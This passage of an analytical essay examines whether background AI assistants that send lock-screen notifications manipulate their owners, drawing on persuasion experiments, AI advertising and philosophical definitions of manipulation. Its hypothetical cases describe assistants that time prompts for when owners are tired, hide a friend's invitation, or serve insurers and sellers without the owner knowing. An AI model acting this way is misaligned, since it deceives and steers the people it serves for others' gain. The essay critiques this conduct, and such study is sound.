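The owner might not notice the change. Suppose the phone finds 80 moments in a month when it could send a message, and the chance that the owner wants the message is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25, it sends 40 messages, worth a total of 40 to the owner. With a threshold of 0.125, it sends 60. The extra 20 do more harm than good, so the total value to the owner falls to 30. That is still better than having no assistant, so the owner has no strong reason to switch it off. The provider's gain rises from 40 to 60.

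A provider could reply that the two totals together have risen from 80 to 90, and that its share pays for a service the owner gets free. This argument is fair if the savings reach the owner and the owner would accept the bargain. But adding the totals assumes that a unit of the provider's revenue is worth the same as a unit of the owner's evening, and nobody asked the owner whether it is.

Providers also have a reason to send fewer messages, because people mute assistants that bother them. If each unwanted message costs the provider 1 in lost future business, the threshold goes back up to 0.22. This incentive protects easily annoyed owners better than patient ones. It also depends on the provider caring about next year's revenue, and a team with a quarterly target for taps may not. A flat subscription removes the payment per message, but a provider that relies on subscriptions may still want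 its assistant to appear active.

The calculation makes a favourable assumption about the provider, that its software gives the owner's interests full weight and also counts the provider's. Software trained only to maximise the provider's revenue would have no incentive to withhold any message that earned money.

### One reminder, two beneficiaries

A conflict of interest can leave no trace in the message itself. In March 2026, thirty experts from universities, industry and government met in Valencia to discuss the security and privacy of AI agents. In their report on the meeting, Jenkins and colleagues describe an assistant that prompts someone to stand up. If it does so because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, it may be serving that person's interests. If it sends the same prompt mainly so that the person complies with an insurer's rules on behaviour, Jenkins and colleagues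 think that it may be exploiting them. (Whether a hidden motive is enough to make a message manipulative is a separate question.)

The example comes from a discussion, and nobody has run it as an experiment. On a given afternoon, the two assistants might show the same words at the same moment, and the person might be better off for standing up either way. The difference would emerge over many afternoons. An assistant that serves the wearer should stop prompting someone who has a sprained ankle or has just come back from a run. An assistant that serves the insurer has no such reason to stop if the contract requires twelve prompts a day. An investigator couldn't tell the two apart from single messages, and would have to look at when each assistant stays silent or at the reward used to train it.

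Jenkins and colleagues also distinguish outsiders who attack an assistant from those who influence it by ordinary commercial means. Advertisers, platform operators, model developers and the makers of connected tools can all shape what an assistant does through contracts, default settings and financial incentives, all of which can be legal and common. This influence becomes more valuable as the assistant learns more about its owner, and the experts warned that data gathered for personalisation may end up in the same tracking systems that fund much of the web.

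### Advertising in late 2026

Advertising in AI assistants has grown quickly this year, so far mostly in products that respond to requests. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). More expensive plans have no ads, and people on the Free plan can opt out in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI chooses ads using the topic of the conversation and the person's past chats, among other things.

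The ad system has since become more elaborate. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad opens a chat with a business-sponsored agent. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced an ad format with pictures and put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and that the ad space is auctioned. Google also sells ads in its AI products. Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026) describes holiday-shopping data that count ads in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as in ChatGPT.

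OpenAI's main promise is that ads don't influence answers. Ads are labelled and kept apart from the answer. OpenAI says they also run on separate systems from the chat model, so advertisers can't shape or rank what it writes. Someone could test this promise by comparing the answers people get with and without ads. OpenAI is developing outside evaluations, but according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), these will examine brand suitability, which concerns the kinds of conversation that ads appear in, rather than whether ads influence answers.

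The same promise seems hard to apply to a background assistant. When a person asks ChatGPT about running shoes, the ad can be kept separate from the answer. A suggestion on a lock screen has no answer beside it, and choosing what to show is the whole service. If a restaurant paid to be one of the two food deliveries that a Dot suggests in OpenAI's demonstration, the payment could affect which restaurants appeared, whether the suggestion appeared, and whether it came at 18:30 or later, when the user was hungrier. A "sponsored" label on the card would reveal only the first of these effects.

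Rules that keep ads away from sensitive subjects would also be harder to apply to a background assistant. NAI's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from an advertising industry group, quotes an OpenAI policy that keeps ads out of "emotionally reliant contexts" and conversations about mental and personal health. Software can check a conversation for such subjects, but a background assistant also draws on the owner's calendar and correspondence, and its notifications may not mention the sensitive information behind them. For example, it might send "You have a free hour" because a therapist cancelled, and a check of that text would find no reason to keep an ad out.

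Results are also easier to measure for advertisers than for users. Advertisers can send OpenAI data on who bought something after seeing an ad, and the company is exploring regional experiments with outside firms to find out how many purchases the ads cause. An's survey found no agreed measure of whether an interruption was worth it to the person interrupted. A company that trained a background assistant to serve both groups would therefore be combining precise numbers about advertisers' interests with guesses about users' interests.

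An assistant may end up serving a seller even if its provider takes no money from anyone. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a seller who controls only the content about its own product can redirect an otherwise honest proactive assistant towards that product. The seller needed no information about the user, because the assistant already had it and used it to explain why the product was a good fit. The recommendation could be accurate and relevant, and the user still made the final choice. Language models simulated all the users in the study, so the results don't show how many real people would accept such a recommendation. But if a user did accept one, the assistant's feedback memory would record an approval, and the next suggestion of the same kind would be more likely to be shown.

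## What changes when no character is speaking

The walk message appears as a bare line on a lock screen. If it came from the Dot called Puck instead, the software could be identical, but the phone's owner would have somebody to argue with or blame. Weiser objected to agents partly because they draw attention to themselves, but noticing an agent may also help people protect themselves.

The table compares the two kinds of assistant on five points. Researchers have directly tested parts of the first two, while the other three depend more on inference.

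| | Conversational assistant with a character | Background assistant without one |
|---|---|---|
| Do people notice an attempt to influence them? | Sometimes, since somebody is addressing them | Less often, since a bare fact seems to have no aim |
| Do they resist? | Sometimes more than they resist plain text, sometimes less | There is little to push back against |
| Can they question it? | Yes, though the answers may persuade them further | Usually not |
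| Do they grow attached? | Some do, especially with repeated use | Probably seldom, though they may come to rely on it |
| Whom do they hold responsible? | The character, and perhaps the company behind it | Themselves, whoever's name is on the message, or nobody |

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, an influential account of how people defend themselves against persuasion, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. People build up this knowledge from dealing with advertisers, salespeople and relatives. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they reinterpret it. For example, a customer trying on a coat hears a shop assistant's "that colour suits you" as part of a sale rather than as an opinion about the colour. The customer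 can then discount the remark, argue with it, or buy the coat anyway because they like it. They may also think less of the shop.

This defence works only if people recognise the attempt to persuade them. According to work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), cited in *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on this research, recognition depends on how readily a persuasive motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the person has to spare. Lock-screen notifications make recognition less likely, because a line like "Rain starts at 21:00" doesn't suggest a motive and people often read it while doing something else.

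*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment that comes close to testing the model directly. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The bot was the same for everyone, but what people were told about it varied. About a third saw no label, another third saw a prominent label identifying the bot as AI, and the rest saw that label plus the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

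Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, 13.1 among those who saw the AI label, and 6.3 among those who had read the instructions. This last group was also more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and reported more counterarguing. This is what the model predicts, but the researchers measured counterarguing after attitudes, so they can't show that one caused the other.

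The AI label probably failed because 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The phone's owner also knows that software produced the walk message, but may never wonder whether the message has a purpose. Still, the experiment shows that having a speaker isn't enough to put people on guard. The researchers introduced the bot to everyone as outreach from a campaign, and people who hadn't read its instructions moved by about 13 points anyway.

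A shopping experiment suggests that influence can be at least as powerful when people notice it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, after secretly picking a random fifth of the titles to promote. The table covers the four groups that were not warned about the promotion. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

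| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would have produced 20%. Hardly anyone detected the changes in ranking, but the changes had little effect. The openly persuasive chatbot was far more effective, and only 22.3% of the people who talked with it reported any bias. When the researchers told it to hide its aim, it became harder to detect and about a third less effective.

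The comparison with a phone is imperfect. These shoppers had come to choose a book and could see the alternatives, whereas the walk message arrives alone, perhaps when the owner wasn't choosing anything. But the result shows that an influence can go unnoticed simply because it is weak.

Salvi and colleagues also let people choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then repeated the offer after revealing which books they had promoted. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, and by 3.2 points where it had only shown the promoted books first. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. People may mind being steered more when they were steered by something that talked to them. Still, most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

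### Resistance to a speaker

People who feel that someone is pressuring them may respond with *reactance*, the irritation and resistance people feel when they sense a threat to their freedom to choose. In extreme cases, they do the opposite of what the message recommends.

If people react this way to being told what to do by *somebody*, a face or a voice should make advice more irritating. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) cites a 2011 online experiment by Roubroeks and colleagues that supports this. Participants read advice on saving energy with a washing machine, presented as text alone, with a still picture of a robot, or with a short film of the robot. Both versions with the robot aroused more reactance than the text alone. The picture added no arguments or orders, so giving the advice a visible source seems to have been enough to increase reactance.

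Experiments with physical robots had similar results. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) compared a non-robot artificial agent with two robots. One robot could speak and blink, while the other also moved its head, changed its expression and varied its intonation. More social cues led to more reactance, particularly among people who felt involved in the task. In *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise* (2017), participants in a game picked the most expressive robot as the most expert adviser but the text-only adviser as the most trusted.

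Other evidence conflicts with this. Cox and colleagues also cite a study of dietary advice by Ghazali and colleagues, in which commanding language aroused more reactance as text than when a robot delivered it with non-verbal cues. A friendly face may make an order seem less rude than it does in print. Adding a character could therefore increase or reduce resistance, depending on how the character behaves and what it asks for.

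The wording matters too, and Cox and colleagues tested it separately. They asked 158 people to imagine plans such as ordering a pizza, which a chatbot then tried to correct. In its direct style, it told people what they should not eat and what they should eat instead. In its polite style, it asked whether they had considered something lighter. The direct style aroused more reactance and made people less inclined to follow the advice. The polite style did better on both measures, but people found it dull. (A third style, in which the chatbot let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, was more surprising and funnier, but it aroused reactance as well.)

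All three styles came from a text chatbot, so the lack of a character can't explain the difference between them. It may not explain the response to the walk message either. "You have a free hour. Rain starts at 21:00" has no speaker, but it also gives no instruction, and either could be why the owner doesn't resent it. "You should go for a walk now" would probably annoy people even as an anonymous notification on a lock screen.

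Low reactance also doesn't mean that a message is persuasive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, reading the bot's instructions halved its influence without making people noticeably angrier. People can calmly discount a message or stop reading such messages altogether, as many do with notifications.

### Influence that takes only a glance

A line on a lock screen has no character, unlike a chatbot, and it also takes very little attention to read. These two differences are easy to confuse. Researchers have studied the second using *ambient displays*, which convey information through things like light at the edge of a person's attention.

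In *Making it not too obvious* (Maan, Merkus and colleagues, 2010), 57 people, nearly all students, set the heating in a simulated Dutch house. Each completed ten tasks, such as heating the house for an evening at home when it was 3°C outside. The researchers told everyone to keep the rooms comfortable while using as little energy as possible. Half saw their consumption in watts, next to a high and a low figure for comparison. For the other half, a lamp lit the wall in a colour that ranged from green for low consumption to red for high.

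People with the coloured light used 544 watts on average, 21% less than the 692 used by people with numbers. They also finished each task sooner, in 36 seconds instead of 45. To find out how much thought each kind of feedback required, the researchers had half the participants listen to spoken numbers during the tasks and press a key whenever they heard an odd number. This distraction lengthened the tasks from 38.7 to 52.0 seconds for people with numerical feedback, but only from 35.1 to 36.9 seconds for people with the light, an increase that could be due to chance. It had no detectable effect on energy use, perhaps because there was no time limit and the people reading numbers took longer instead.

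Despite its title, *Making it not too obvious* tested a lamp whose influence was mostly open. The researchers had explained how it worked and had asked people to save energy, and it lit up the wall behind the desk. Saving energy also caused no discomfort, because the house was simulated. Maan and colleagues point out that the light did part of the evaluation for people. Red meant that consumption was high, whereas people who saw numbers had to compare three figures to work this out. The experiment can't show how much of the 21% came from the light being easy to read and how much from the evaluation it conveyed.

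Rogers, Hazlewood and colleagues (2010), in *Ambient influence*, installed twinkling lights and abstract displays in a workplace to encourage people to take the stairs instead of the lift, and to reflect on the choice. People's logged behaviour changed significantly, even though they said they were not aware of having changed.

The lights may have influenced people unconsciously, a possibility that Rogers and colleagues discuss. A more ordinary explanation is that the shift was too small for any one person to notice, even though it showed up in the building's log. Suppose the displays raised the share of trips by the stairs from 40% to 45% (these numbers are invented). If nobody switched the other way, people did what they would have done anyway on 95 trips out of 100, so somebody who says "I haven't changed" may be almost right. The shoppers who underestimated the influence of AI summaries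 are a different case, because the researchers in that experiment had measured how far each person's own ratings moved.

The robot and light experiments changed different things, as the next table shows, so they do not amount to a single finding that influence works better without a speaker.

| | Takes sustained attention | Takes a glance |
|---|---|---|
| Has a character | A chat with Puck | A one-line reminder signed by Puck |
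| Has no character | A paragraph of advice, or a figure in watts | A coloured light, or the walk message |

The washing-machine experiment added a character to advice that people had to read either way. The heating experiment made feedback easier to take in, with no character in either version. Someone who switches from chatting with Puck to receiving anonymous notifications on a lock screen loses the character and also gets messages that are easier to take in, so neither experiment can predict the result.

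A micro-randomised trial could separate the two factors. Software would randomly choose one of the four forms for the same suggestion, or send nothing, and would occasionally ask whether the person thought anyone was trying to influence them. If character matters most, adding Puck's name to a one-line reminder should make people more wary. If attention matters most, the name would make little difference, so signing notifications with a friendly name would do little to protect the people who read them.

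### What a conversation adds

The strongest evidence that a speaker can increase influence comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In two of them, some people read a 200-word persuasive message while others discussed the issue with a model. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, which implies that the static messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10.

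Much of the advantage seems to come from information. The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation under these instructions, while the walk message contains two.

A lock screen rarely lets an owner ask the assistant, "Why are you telling me this?" The owner loses a possible safeguard but also avoids the further persuasion that an answer could bring. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The answer may also be wrong about the assistant itself. If a separate program decided to show the walk message because the owner had tapped on similar ones, a chat model without access to that program could only guess at the reason.

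*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people's opinions changed by similar amounts whether they read a static message or had a conversation, and whether they were dealing with a human or a bot. It suggests that an argument's clarity and relevance may matter more than its format. The estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues seems more reliable because their samples were so large, but even in their experiments a static message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

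Outside an experiment, the shorter format also has the advantage that people will read it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was most persuasive in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and notes that these are hard to reproduce with unpaid participants. It also reports that messages tend to differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness. Suppose one phone owner in 100 agrees to a conversation that moves them by 10 points, while 60 in 100 read a single line that moves them by half a point. Both rates and the half point are invented. The conversation would produce 10 points of total change per 100 owners and the line would produce 30, and the phone can send another line the next day.

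A face and a voice can make conversation even more effective. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups talked about sustainability with a speaking avatar: a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Immediately afterwards, all four avatar groups chose more sustainable products in a mock shop than either of the other groups, with no significant differences among the avatars.

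The most useful comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, which had the same facts and similarly neutral instructions. The difference must have come from the face, the voice or the act of speaking aloud, though the experiment can't separate these. The avatars did no worse than the chatbot, although they should have if a character mainly provoked resistance. This may be because each avatar talked with its listener for at least five minutes, while the robot in the washing-machine experiment only accompanied some advice.

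The effect of some characters may also last. Among the 287 people who came back about two months later, those assigned to the whale still chose more sustainable products than those who had no conversation. They had been invited to another session with the whale in between, so this wasn't the effect of a single meeting. Nobody bought anything in either session, so the choices cost people no money.

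### Warmth, familiarity and attachment

Designers often give a character a warm manner and knowledge of its user, but neither reliably makes it more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to judge a budget for flood defences in an invented city. Experts recommended the budget, and then an AI assistant argued against their assessment. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone. Its tone was either neutral or warm (with praise and emojis), and for some people it explained its points using their own work, studies or hobbies.

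The neutral assistant that made no reference to people's backgrounds reduced their confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both reduced confidence about as much as the neutral one. One possible explanation, which Yazan and colleagues did not test, is that praise and personal references signalled an intent to persuade. Alternatively, the analogies may have diluted the arguments, or the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.

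This result suggests that less personality can sometimes mean more influence, but it is weak evidence about assistants with no character at all. People still talked with the neutral assistant, and they rated its warmth above the midpoint. The styles also had no detectable effect on decisions. In each group, 54% to 60% of the people who had initially approved the budget later rejected it.

Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that personalising the arguments made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. A background assistant's knowledge of its owner may therefore matter more for choosing what to mention and when than for wording the message.

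Attachment differs from persuasion and seems to need time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Changes in how close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had information about them. The paper also describes an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a chatbot's relationship-building behaviour had some effect on attachment, and personalisation made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

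Closeness seems more likely to depend on repeated *exchange* than on exposure alone, since people don't grow attached to their lock screens, which may show them dozens of messages a day for years. Social penetration theory, which Akbulut and colleagues draw on, holds that people grow close by gradually telling each other more about themselves. A background assistant can learn that its owner has a therapist or a sick parent without the owner telling it anything. The five-day study can't test whether closeness depends on exchange, because everyone in it had conversations.

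Owners benefit in some ways from not being attached to the assistant. Someone who likes Puck may forgive its bad suggestions or feel slightly guilty about declining a good one, but can dismiss an unsigned notification without worrying about anyone's feelings. Owners can still rely on an assistant they aren't attached to, and might miss dinner if it stopped sending reminders.

### Whom people blame

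Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also suggests that people blamed the organisation behind the bot once they learned what it was trying to do. People who had read the bot's instructions rated the bot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than people who saw only the AI label. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone had none of these effects.

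With the walk message, it is much harder for the recipient to know whom to blame. Somebody who goes out at 19:40 and gets soaked at 20:30 might blame the forecaster, the phone's maker, whoever designed the reward, or their own optimism. If they already think the walk was their own idea, they will probably blame their optimism. When a reminder never arrives, it is even harder to hold anyone else responsible, because a person who forgets a dinner usually blames their own memory.

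Summaries cause a different problem because they appear under someone else's name. Apple's false headline, for example, appeared under the BBC's. A harsh summary of Joe's message about dinner would make Joe seem rude. A real person or organisation gets blamed for words written by software they don't control.

A character would fix this only in part. If Puck had written the summary under its own name, the reader would know that Joe hadn't written it, and would find it easier to complain. But the name wouldn't make it any clearer who should answer the complaint, because a reader who is annoyed with a fuzzy creature may not think about the company that decided what Puck would learn to maximise.

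### Whether rules for AI characters cover notifications

Some of the rules that leading developers publish for their models concern influence. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours. This is a sensible default for a chatbot discussing politics, but it doesn't fit a reminder very well, since the owner who went for a walk hadn't changed their mind about anything.

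OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a later principle that fits better, "No other objectives". It commits the company to optimising the model's responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. Applied to a background assistant, this would rule out rewarding it for taps as such, and therefore the training that taught the three-wording bandit to send teasers.

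Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* calls it the "final authority" on how the company wants Claude to behave, and requires any other training or instructions to be consistent with it. That description makes no distinction between a long answer and eight words on a lock screen. But Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says it applies to the company's "mainline, general-access" models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating how such models can meet the constitution's core objectives. This limit matters for notifications because they are a natural job for a small specialised model, like the one Apple uses for summaries.

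Even a mainline model that follows its rules perfectly might not make much difference, because its rules cover what it writes, while much of a background assistant's influence comes from selection and timing. Suppose a phone maker asks such a model for several wordings of the walk message, and the model supplies only honest and informative ones. The phone maker's own software then keeps whichever gets the most taps, decides when to show it, and discards the message about the unanswered letter from the bank. The model had no part in these decisions and may have no information about them.

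The rules cover more when the model runs the whole process. OpenAI's "chain of command", which determines whose instructions take priority, also covers agents that have to fill in missing details and limit their effects on the real world. If the model behind a Dot decides whether to mention the rain, that decision is part of the model's behaviour, so the rules should apply to it. In a phone that uses a separate threshold, code outside the model makes this decision, and no such document mentions that code.

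The phone maker could choose to apply the same standard to its whole system. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that an earlier version was being released into the public domain so that other developers could adopt and adapt it. But the commitment about revenue concerns OpenAI's own intentions, so it wouldn't prevent a phone maker that pays for access to the model from factoring its own gain from each delivered message into the threshold.

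## When unnoticed influence is manipulation

Suppose four phones show the same walk message at 19:40, and all four owners go out. Only the reason for the message differs.

- Requested: last month, the owner asked the phone for help with getting more exercise.
- Tired: the software has learned that this owner goes along with suggestions when too tired to think about them, and it waited for such an evening.
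- Insurer: a health insurer pays the phone's maker for every walk, and the owner doesn't know.
- Invitation: at 19:30 a friend wrote to invite the owner round at eight. The software held the friend's message back, because it has learned that owners walk less when they have something else to do.

Some of these messages seem worse than others, and their wording can't explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, separates two questions: which influences are manipulative, and what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. Most philosophers don't include wrongness in the definition of manipulation. For example, an interrogator who plays on a terrorist's feelings to find a hidden bomb is plausibly manipulating her, and plausibly right to do so. On a common view, there is always a reason not to send a manipulative message,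 but other reasons can outweigh it.

Some influence may be unavoidable, but that doesn't make every deliberate use of it acceptable. A phone's maker might object that software with room for one line has to leave something out, so it can't help steering people. The encyclopedia answers this kind of defence with the example of a packed subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

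### Influence that people don't know about

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence and distinguish it from persuasion and coercion. A manager at a car dealership, for example, wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that shoppers stay out longer in summer, or offers overtime pay, she is using persuasion, because the decision stays with the staff. If she threatens their jobs, she is using coercion, which leaves them one acceptable option, although they still know what they are doing and why. Manipulation removes that knowledge by influencing a decision without the person's awareness, or in a way the person is unlikely to detect because it defeats assumptions that are usually reliable.

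The part about assumptions matters for notifications because an owner who reads the walk message knows that it exists. Susser and colleagues give the example of graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Few smokers know the psychology behind the pictures, but they correctly assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had in fact bribed the officials, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, the same pictures would have been manipulative all along. The insurer's message is similar, because the phone's owner assumes that it mentioned the rain for the owner's benefit.

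Manipulators typically also exploit some weakness in how people decide, and target a particular person. Susser and colleagues think both features make hidden influence more worrying, though neither is strictly necessary for manipulation. They describe reports that Uber sent messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" to drivers who were trying to log off, which plays on people's preoccupation with reaching goals. The drivers could read the whole message, just as the tired owner can see the suggestion, but the owner doesn't see that the software chose a moment when their resistance was low.

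Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear." She eventually cancels. He hides nothing, yet most people would say that he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues deny it. They would say that her father coerced her if she couldn't resist, and that she gave way to a bad reason if she could. Either way, she knew what he was doing and took it into account. This reply is consistent, but it excludes one of the most common uses of the word "manipulation." Other researchers are more cautious. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on language models, treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation rather than part of its definition.

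The philosopher Michael Klenk raises another objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride isn't manipulating the buyer if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman does the same thing either way. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing manipulation, which requires success, from *manipulative practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's appeal could still be a manipulative practice. The distinction also suits phones, because nobody can establish what one owner was thinking at 19:40.

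Exactly what has to be hidden is harder to define. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that if it is how an influence was generated, all unlabeled AI writing would count as manipulative, however harmless. Asking instead whether the influence defeats a reliable assumption avoids this problem, but people's assumptions change. If owners came to believe that companies pay for most lock-screen suggestions, the insurer's message would no longer defeat a reliable assumption, so by this account it would stop being manipulative, even though the insurer had sent the same message and made the same payment.

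### Influence that leaves too little room for reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein counts words or actions as manipulative when they fail to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. This explains what is wrong with sending the message when the phone's owner is tired, and we don't have to decide what is hidden to see it. Even if the phone's settings page disclosed that the software picks evenings when the owner is tired, the owner would be no better able to think at 19:40.

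But many harmless influences, such as shouting "car!" at a friend who is stepping off a kerb, engage no reflection at all. Sunstein can reply that the word "sufficiently" covers such cases, because the situation determines how much reflection a person is owed, and the friend is owed almost none.

Susser and colleagues think this reply makes it hard to describe manipulation that is justified, because the definition depends on how much reflection people *ought* to get. Sunstein accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified in extreme circumstances, such as saving a kidnapping victim. But if the rescuers were justified in giving the kidnapper so little to reflect on, then that amount was apparently sufficient, and by the definition they didn't manipulate anyone.

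Sunstein has since changed the wording. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' interview *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation "a form of trickery" that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. He had just told the interviewer how sad he would be if readers disliked his book, mentioning his two children and two dogs, and then pointed out that this was manipulation. The joke is a good counterexample to the hidden-influence account because he did it openly, but it is less clear how it involved trickery. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein concedes that no single definition covers every case.

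The requested message probably passes Sunstein's test, because deciding whether to take a walk doesn't require long deliberation and the owner had already done some reflecting a month earlier, when asking for help. The invitation message fails, because people can't deliberate about an option they haven't heard of. The insurer's message is harder to judge. The owner who receives it has as much chance to think about the walk as the owner who asked for help, but no chance to think about the insurer's part in it, and Sunstein's definition doesn't settle whether that matters.

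### Influence that puts a fault into someone's thinking

Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation starts from the idea that there are ideals for mental states. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand. According to Noggle, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

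The ideal for attention applies especially well to notifications. Every version of the walk message draws attention to the free hour and the rain. That is a reasonable focus for the owner who wanted exercise. But the owner with the invitation falsely believes the hour is free, and is thinking about the weather while a friend waits for an answer.

Two examples from Susser and colleagues show how far this account is from theirs. In the first, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and some friends parade the finest martinis in front of you. In the second, other friends hear that you plan to spend an evening drinking, which you agree you shouldn't do. They know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them online. You read the articles and stay sober.

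On Noggle's account, the martinis are manipulative because they create a desire for something you have reason to avoid, while the articles are not obviously manipulative because they give you relevant truths. Susser and colleagues think the articles are manipulative and the martinis are not. You knew what the friends with the martinis were doing, so the decision to drink was yours, but you would feel manipulated if you found out why the articles had appeared. The articles are very close to what a background assistant does at its best, when it is accurate and helpful but follows a plan that the person doesn't know about. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the articles will probably not mind a phone that does the same.

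Noggle's account has the most trouble explaining why pressure is manipulative. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times doesn't give a parent any false beliefs, but the nagging still seems manipulative. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that pressure also works through a mistake, because it gets people to act against their better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people. This reply seems doubtful for at least some nagging, since a parent might sensibly decide that a quiet evening is worth buying the phone.

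If Noggle is right about pressure, whether the message to the tired owner is manipulative depends on the owner. The message induced a mistake if she had resolved to go to bed early but went out anyway, but not if she had no reason to stay in and needed only a small push. The insurer's message probably isn't manipulative, because a walk does the owner the same good whoever pays for it. The owner has a false belief about why the phone sent the message, but it isn't obvious that this belief is relevant to whether to go for a walk.

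### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

For Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, what all manipulation has in common is carelessness. His definition has two parts. A person acts manipulatively if they

1. aim for someone to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
2. disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

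The second part concerns the method, not the goal. A parent may have excellent reasons for wanting a child in bed by eight, but telling the child a story about monsters doesn't reveal those reasons. This account covers open manipulation, such as guilt trips, as easily as hidden manipulation.

Klenk applies it to push notifications from the meditation app Headspace. If its designers chose the notifications because they show people reasons to meditate, the notifications aren't manipulative. If the designers wanted engagement no matter what, they are. One way to tell is to ask whether the designers would have sent the same notifications even if these had revealed no reasons to anyone. (Klenk's article treats "no" as the incriminating answer, but this must be a slip, since his definition requires "yes".)

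The insurer's message and the message timed for a tired evening both look bad on this test. An insurer that pays for walks benefits equally from any wording that gets the owner to walk, and software that waits until the owner is tired relies on their lack of resistance rather than on the reasons for walking.

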